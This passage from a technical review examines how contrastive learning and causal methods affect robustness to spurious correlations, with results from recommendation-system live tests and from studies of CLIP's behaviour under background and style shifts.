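Recommendation systems allow a different kind of test, because a company can randomly assign users to two versions of a model. Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, ran such a test at Spotify with millions of users. The production model learns from logs of tracks that an earlier system recommended, so a track's features may correlate with the listener's features for reasons unrelated to whether the listener would enjoy the track. Those correlations can change when the model ranks a wider range of tracks.

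The training objective rewards information in the track's representation $g(T)$ that helps to predict the outcome $Y$, such as whether the user plays the track, once the user's features $Z$ are known. It penalises information that the representation shares with $Z$:

$$I(g(T);Y\mid Z)-\lambda\, I(g(T);Z)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The predictor still receives $Z$ directly.

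This method uses InfoNCE to train a second network, the critic, to match each track's representation to the right user and session. The encoder receives the critic's training signal with its sign reversed, so it learns to make the matching harder, whereas in ordinary contrastive learning the encoder learns to make it easier. The live test is therefore evidence for removing a suspected spurious dependence, not for contrastive learning.

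The live test is strong evidence for that narrower claim. The two versions had the same capacity and performed similarly on the offline data. Over two weeks, the new version increased track streams by 0.75% (95% confidence interval 0.54% to 0.96%) and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. Felekis and colleagues describe these gains as similar in size to those from the last complete rebuild of the ranking model. The test results don't identify which correlations the encoder dropped. The theory also assumes that the recorded user features include all the relevant common causes, which the researchers think is almost certainly untrue in production.

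A partly simulated test shows the mechanism more directly. The researchers took real user and video features, generated artificial clicks, and added a shortcut feature that was correlated with the user in training but random at test. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a clicked video above an unclicked one.

| Method | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut random |
|---|---|---|
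| Ordinary training | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| DCCL, a contrastive method | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| Penalty on shared information | 0.722 | 0.721 |
| Randomising the shortcut in training | 0.724 | 0.724 |

The penalty removed almost all of the drop but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. DCCL, which does train with positive and negative pairs, did no better than ordinary training. It is designed to correct for popularity and conformity, so this result doesn't show that other contrastive pairs would fail. The last method requires knowing exactly how the shortcut arises, which an engineer would rarely know.

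*Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) reports a less well-controlled live test. Over two weeks on NetEase Cloud Music, a causal model increased listening time by 1.0% for songs and 1.6% for podcasts. The model supplied candidates in addition to those from the existing system, so the gain could have come from having more candidates rather than from the causal method.

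### A protocol for the comparison

To test whether contrastive pretraining would make the cow detector more robust, an engineer should first give every method the same farm photographs, network and output size. If one network starts from pretrained weights, they all should. The supervised network should receive the same augmentations as the contrastive one, as it did in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, because otherwise colour distortion alone could account for a difference. Adding an autoencoder and BYOL would help show whether a gain comes from training without labels, from related views or from the negatives.

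Tuning needs the same care, as DomainBed showed. Each method should get the same number of trials, and the engineer should pick each method's best trial using held-out farm photographs. If the engineer uses beach photographs to choose the settings, the final score has to come from a separate set of beach photographs. The choice of layer is part of the tuning, so the engineer should try the same set of layers for every encoder.

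*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of 16 encoders for satellite images, is a good model for the next step. It holds the type of head and the training procedure constant, so differences in the results come from the encoders. For the cow detector, the engineer would train one head on farm photographs and another on a stated number of labelled beach photographs. A whitened version of the first head would be a cheap addition. The supervised baseline should also have the option of fine-tuning on the same beach labels. The results for the two main heads can then be read together:

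| Ordinary head on the beach | Retrained head on the beach | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder better | Contrastive encoder better | Pretraining preserved a useful feature, and the ordinary head uses it |
| No difference | Contrastive encoder better | Pretraining preserved the feature, but using it requires new labels |
| Contrastive encoder better | No difference | Both encoders contain the feature, but the contrastive one makes it easier to use |
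| No difference | No difference | No sign that pretraining improved robustness |

The engineer should report the accuracies as well as the drop, because of the problem with FMoW. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds and use a large enough test set. With 500 beach photographs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a one-point difference between two systems could easily be due to chance.

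Finally, the comparison should cover several strengths of shift. The engineer could build training sets in which 100%, 95% or 80% of the cows stand on grass, with the same number of photographs in each, and test every system on sites where that share is unchanged, somewhat lower or reversed. The training share matters because, as with the coloured shapes, an advantage at 100% may disappear once the training set includes a few exceptions. The test share should also vary, since grass still helps to identify cows under a mild shift.

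## Finding out why CLIP is robust

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is the best-known robust contrastive model. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions. In 2021, Radford and colleagues found that it was more accurate on shifted versions of ImageNet than ordinary classifiers that matched it on ImageNet itself. CLIP differed from those classifiers in its data, its loss, its use of language and its way of choosing a class, so the result did not show which of these differences made it robust.

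### Training on captions, classifying with prompts

CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, both with outputs of length one. Training takes a batch of $K$ images $x_i$ with their captions $t_i$ and applies InfoNCE in both directions:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x_i)^\top g(t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{f(x_i)^\top g(t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{f(x_i)^\top g(t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{f(x_j)^\top g(t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

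The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. The negatives come from the other pairs in the batch.

A trained CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. An engineer writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. CLIP then assigns an image to the class whose prompt vector is most similar to the image's vector.

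Researchers measure the benefit as effective robustness. On a plot of accuracy on a shifted test set against accuracy on ImageNet, models trained on ImageNet fall close to a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line, so higher overall accuracy alone doesn't count as robustness. Zero-shot CLIP stood well above the line. However, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that this advantage shrank when Radford and colleagues trained a linear head on CLIP's image encoder with labels. Part of the robustness therefore came from the zero-shot classifier, which wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels and so couldn't learn their spurious correlations. This fits the linear head bias that Shi and colleagues measured.

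### Removing sketches from the training data

In 2022, Fang and colleagues varied the training data, the loss and the language supervision to try to separate the possible explanations for CLIP's robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) summarises their findings: models trained on the same data distribution had similar effective robustness whether they used CLIP's loss, SimCLR followed by fine-tuning, or ordinary supervised training, and dataset size also mattered little. These results are strong evidence against the idea that robustness requires a contrastive loss or captions.

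They don't show which property of the data helped. Web images might be so varied that a model trained on them learns better features, or they might simply include many images like those in the test sets. A model that has seen millions of sketches during training isn't generalising to a new distribution when it recognises another sketch.

An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues had removed near-duplicates of the test images from the training data, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The 2024 study therefore removed the whole category. The researchers started from LAION-200M, a deduplicated collection of about 200 million captioned web images. They hand-labelled 19,000 of these and 12,000 test images, classing an image as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were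 flat or simplified. Classifiers trained on 13,000 of the labels then sorted the collection, with thresholds set for 98% precision. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained at least 5% of images from the wrong category.

They trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on four sets of 57 million pairs. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

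| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images stayed about the same. All four models used the same loss and learned from captions, so neither the loss nor the captions can account for most of CLIP's success on renditions. A fairly small share of renditions was enough for the higher accuracy, since they made up an estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample. The accuracy ratio between the model trained on natural images and one trained on a random sample hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images. A larger set of photographs is therefore unlikely to close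 the gap, though the researchers couldn't test this at CLIP's original scale.

The experiment is consistent with some real generalisation. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But some of the 17.8% may come from renditions the classifier missed, since a 2% error rate would leave about a million misclassified images in the training set.

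It also leaves part of CLIP's robustness unexplained. On three shifted sets of natural images, including ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture, so renditions can't explain the robustness there. The diversity of the photographs might explain it, as Fang and colleagues' results suggest. But every model trained on LAION in this comparison used CLIP's loss, so the comparison can't rule out that the loss contributes.

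### What captions can add

Xue and colleagues argue that the loss and the captions do contribute to CLIP's robustness, through two mechanisms. The first, intra-class contrasting, occurs between image-caption pairs of the same class. If a batch contains several photographs of cows on grass, the words "cow" and "grass" fit all of them, so the encoders have to match each photograph with its own caption using details that differ between the photographs, such as the colour and shape of each cow. An ordinary classifier only has to output "cow" for all of them, which it can do from the grass alone.

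Xue and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model with linear encoders and a linear version of the loss. Each image has a core feature $z_{\text{core}}$, centred on 1 for cows and −1 for the other class, with variance $\sigma^2$. It also has a spurious feature $z_{\text{spu}}$ that varies less around its own centre of 1 or −1. That centre matches the class with probability $p$ in training and half the time at test. After training, the similarity of an image to the prompt for "cow" is approximately

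$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}}$$

A more variable core feature therefore receives more weight. If $\sigma=1$ and $p$ is close to 1, the core feature has a weight of 2 and the spurious feature a weight of 1. For a cow with a misleading background, the score is about $2z_{\text{core}}-1$, which is positive when $z_{\text{core}}$ exceeds 0.5, as it does 69% of the time. When the background agrees with the class, accuracy is 93%, so the average is 81%. The best possible classifier would score 84%. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier proved that a supervised linear classifier in the same setting scores at most 67% overall, and at most 33% when the background is misleading.

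Captions have to describe the core feature in detail for this to work. If they all read "cow", the weight on the core feature falls to 1 and accuracy with misleading backgrounds falls to 50%. Describing the grass in more or less detail makes no difference. The analysis also assumes the prompt for a class contains no trace of the spurious feature. This may not hold for real prompts, because a text encoder trained on captions such as "a cow in a field" may associate "cow" with fields.

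The second mechanism is inter-class feature sharing. Suppose every training photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some photographs labelled "wolf" have bare trees in the background. Supervised training doesn't push a classifier to learn from those trees, since they don't help it recognise wolves. If the captions mention the trees, a contrastive model can learn that trees needn't be green.

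In the theorem for this mechanism, the accuracy of contrastive training depends sharply on how many pairs of classes share features. Suppose a spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, and both appear in other classes at a third of their usual strength. Supervised training then scores at most 60% under shift. Contrastive training scores 100% if more than 1,792 pairs of classes share these features, but at most 50% if fewer do. If the captions omit some of the background features, even more classes are needed. Captions from the whole web may cover enough kinds of object, but the theorem is no reason to expect the same benefit from a small dataset about a few species.

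Xue and colleagues tested the first mechanism on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the background colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images. Contrastive training was more robust than supervised training when the simulated captions identified the exact digit, and much less so when they identified only the class. Specifying the shade of the background in the captions made little difference, as predicted.

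They then used two real caption datasets, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested on six shifted versions of ImageNet. The contrastive models had higher effective robustness than the supervised ones, and replacing the captions with class labels reduced it. In a separate experiment, changing the loss so that it no longer contrasted pairs of the same class also reduced effective robustness. The results of these direct tests of the loss and the captions contradict the view that only the images matter.

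But the practical benefit was small, because the contrastive models were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet and so were only about as accurate as the supervised models on the shifted sets. In the main comparison, only a small network was trained on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, and much of what those encoders could recognise came from their earlier training data. The effect of contrasting within a class appeared only when the researchers trained encoders from scratch. Both mechanisms probably exist, but these experiments don't show that they explain much of the original CLIP result.

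### Causal factors shared by image and text

A stronger claim is that CLIP is robust because its encoders recover causal factors. In *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning* (2026), Chen, Xiao and colleagues try to derive this from an identifiability theorem. They take the theorem from *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025), which extends the earlier results on image–caption pairs to text generated one word at a time.

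The assumptions resemble those of Daunhawer and colleagues, including smooth, invertible mixing functions and continuous variables. Under these assumptions, encoders that minimise CLIP's loss on infinitely many image-caption pairs recover, as a block, the hidden variables $z_{\text{inv}}$ that the image and caption share.

As with the earlier theorem, discrete words don't fit the continuity assumption well, and the shared block includes any background that captions mention. The block is called "causal" because it causes the image and the caption, but some of what it contains may not be a stable guide to the label.

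Chen, Xiao and colleagues recognise this and also assume that $z_{\text{inv}}$ splits into a class part and an environment part, and that words for the context depend only on the environment part. They then connect CLIP to invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for learning features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. According to their theorem, CLIP's objective becomes equivalent to IRM's if training also aligns each image with a copy of its caption with the environment words deleted.

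The theorem considers only encoders that exactly minimise the ordinary CLIP loss, and the recovery theorem implies that these encoders keep the whole shared block. They therefore can't discard the environment, so an image's representation can't fully match a caption that omits it. The practical method avoids this conflict by minimising a weighted sum of the two losses, but then the claimed equivalence doesn't strictly apply.

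To edit the captions, the researchers used the language model LLaMA 3 to extract one object and one background term from each LAION caption. They deleted phrases such as "in the forest" or "oil painting", and sometimes swapped captions between images of the same class. They then continued training an existing CLIP model on a mixture of edited and original pairs to produce CLIP-IRM. This approach resembles the re-pairing methods for spurious features, but it edits text instead of using new photographs.

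### Looking for an invariant part of CLIP's features

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, leave CLIP's weights unchanged and look for stable information in its features. Their causal model divides the latent factors into invariant ones, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and variant ones, such as the bird's apparent colour by day or night. The class affects both kinds, but the environment affects only the variant ones.

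Song and colleagues assume that the mixing function is invertible and that CLIP's similarity scores agree with those of an ideal encoder on enough pairs of descriptions. Under these assumptions, CLIP's features are a linear blend of the true factors, so some linear projection isolates the invariant ones. They infer from CLIP's strong performance that it can meet the condition on similarity scores. This inference is weak because a model can classify well without representing every latent factor linearly.

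Finding the projection requires pairs in which only the variant factors differ. Suppose CLIP's features have two coordinates, animal plus light and animal minus light. A photograph with animal 3 and light 1 has the features (4, 2), and changing the light to 2 gives (5, 1). Both coordinates change, but their sum stays 6, so projecting onto the sum keeps the animal and removes the light.

With many features and pairs, the method, called CLIP-ICM, chooses a matrix $A$ with perpendicular columns of length one by minimising

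$$\|\hat Z-AA^\top\hat Z\|^2+\lambda\|A^\top(\hat Z-\hat Z')\|^2$$

Here $\hat Z$ contains the original features and $\hat Z'$ those of the altered versions. The first term preserves as much of the original information as possible, and the second penalises directions that change within a pair. Song and colleagues call the altered versions interventional data, but in practice these are ordinary augmentations, such as greyscale and blur, or captions edited by a language model. The method therefore depends on human judgement about what may change, as other augmentation-based methods do.

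The table gives zero-shot accuracy before and after each method. CLIP-IRM is the version with the larger image encoder, and CLIP-ICM uses both altered images and altered captions.

| Benchmark | CLIP → CLIP-IRM | CLIP → CLIP-ICM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 97.7% → 98.6% | 96.1% → 97.7% |
| VLCS | 73.4% → 83.3% | 82.4% → 86.2% |
| OfficeHome | 85.4% → 88.3% | 71.5% → 84.6% |
| DomainNet | 76.7% → 78.1% | 56.8% → 61.1% |
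| NICO++ | 88.7% → 91.8% | – |
| Terra Incognita | – | 34.2% → 52.5% |
| Average | 84.4% → 88.0% | 68.2% → 76.4% |

Chen, Xiao and colleagues report CLIP's average as 83.4%, but the five scores average 84.4%. The gains are consistent within each study, but the two studies' starting scores for CLIP differ by 14 points on OfficeHome and 20 points on DomainNet, which is more than either method gains on those datasets.

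The gains don't establish that the causal explanation is correct. For CLIP-IRM, the researchers started the list of environment words with the benchmarks' domain names, such as "sketch" and "clipart", and compared the extracted objects with the benchmarks' class names. The model therefore had information about the shift before it was tested. PACS and DomainNet also consist partly of paintings and sketches, which are common in web data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' argument implies that high accuracy on these benchmarks is weak evidence of generalisation to unseen kinds of image.

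Terra Incognita, the dataset of wildlife camera images, is a better test, and CLIP-ICM gained 18 points on it. It still gained nearly 16 when it used only altered images. The alterations change colour and sharpness but don't replace the background, so CLIP-ICM can't have gained those points by learning directly that backgrounds are irrelevant. It may have become less sensitive to colour, which could help because the cameras often record no colour at night. CLIP-ICM also estimates its projection using images from the benchmark's other locations, and some of the gain may come from that adaptation.

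The same dataset shows how easily training can damage CLIP. A linear head trained on the other locations scored 60.2% at a new location, while one trained on the new location itself scored 83.0%. The CLIP-ICM projection raised the score of the head trained on other locations to 66.5%. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on some species, accuracy on those species at new locations rose from 33.9% to 63.6%, but accuracy on the others fell from 34.5% to 24.6%.

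### Polar bears on snow and on dirt

Most tests of CLIP use shifts in style. In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal to test the effect of spurious backgrounds instead. Its photographs of 45 kinds of animal are split into two groups, one with typical backgrounds, such as snow for polar bears, and one with less common backgrounds, such as dirt. CLIP models consistently did worse on the second group, which suggested that they relied on the background.

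Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph, then cropped the image to one object, replaced the background with plain grey and classified the image again. If the background had caused the whole gap between the groups, the gap should have disappeared.

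| Model and treatment | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| CLIP, original photographs | 15.0 points |
| CLIP, object cropped onto grey | 8.5 points |
| AlphaCLIP, original photographs | 17.0 points |
| AlphaCLIP, object marked with a mask | 15.2 points |

Cropping out the background closed 6.5 points of CLIP's 15-point gap, which suggests that the background plays a sizeable role. However, cropping also made the animals larger, so some of those 6.5 points may reflect their size. More than half of the gap remained, so the animals in the second group must also be harder to recognise for other reasons.

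The AlphaCLIP result is weaker evidence because the background stays in the picture. This version of CLIP receives the mask as an extra channel that marks where to focus. A gap of 15.2 points could mean that the background hardly matters, or that the model uses it despite the mask.

Masking helped more on Waterbirds. CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0% when Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to choose the object mask. CLIP's features therefore distinguish the birds well once the background is gone. But it rose to only 86.8% without the true label, because the method often chose a worse mask.

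In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) are more sceptical about CounterAnimal. They divide an image into groups of similar patches, stop CLIP from attending to one group at a time, and measure how much the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. They attribute a mistake to the background if the most influential groups lie mainly there. If those groups lie on the object, they use a language model to judge whether CLIP has confused two similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

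CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the images in the easier group and 46.6% in the harder one. Only 6.2% and 7.3% of those mistakes, respectively, were background-driven, while about 60% were confusions between similar classes. As a share of all images, background-driven mistakes rose from 2.0% in the easier group to 3.4% in the harder one, so by this count they account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates.

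The two estimates differ partly because the studies used CLIP models of different sizes, but they also measure different things. CLIP might rely mainly on the bear in a photograph but still use the snow to choose between two species. Agarwal and colleagues would class a resulting error as confusion between similar animals, even though changing the background would correct it. Removing the background tests its effect more directly. Agarwal and colleagues' evidence does show that a drop in accuracy between two groups of photographs is a poor measure of reliance on the background, especially since the photographs also differ in other ways, such as the animal's pose.

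### Newer encoders on controlled images

To separate these influences, Agarwal and colleagues built the COVAR dataset. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then changed one other property at a time, including the object's size and the viewpoint.

Replacing only the background of photographs lowered a standard CLIP's accuracy by an average of 24 points. The drop varied by class, from almost nothing to more than 50 points. This suggests that backgrounds matter considerably, though the editing model may also have altered the objects or produced unnatural pictures.

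The researchers tested 18 encoders, including versions of SigLIP 2 (a more recent family of image–text models) and a large model trained on the filtered web dataset DFN-5B. The last two columns show the share of each model's mistakes that were caused by the background.

| Encoder | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, object also resized | Background-driven, new background | Background-driven, object also resized |
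|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 57.6% | 31.8% | 15.3% | 28.4% |
| LAION-2B, ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-SO/14 | 63.3% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 42.3% |
| DFN-5B, ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

The newer encoders were more accurate than the original CLIP models in every condition shown, but they had the same weaknesses. Changing the object's size lowered the accuracy of all five models by at least 25 points and considerably raised the share of mistakes caused by the background. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much, but for most encoders it barely raised that share. A model can therefore fail under a shift without relying on a spurious background.

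Higher accuracy also didn't always mean less reliance on the background. With new backgrounds, the SigLIP 2 model in the table made background-driven mistakes on 9.3% of all images, compared with 7.5% for the smaller and older OpenAI model and 5.5% for the DFN-5B model.

These encoders differ in data, size, resolution and, in the case of SigLIP, loss function, so we can't tell from the table which difference was responsible. Two other ViT-B models were both trained on DataComp-1B, another filtered dataset, but divided images into patches of different sizes. When the objects were resized, the background caused 50.7% of the mistakes made by the model with coarser patches and 30.5% of those made by the model with finer patches. Architecture can therefore change how much a contrastive model relies on the background.
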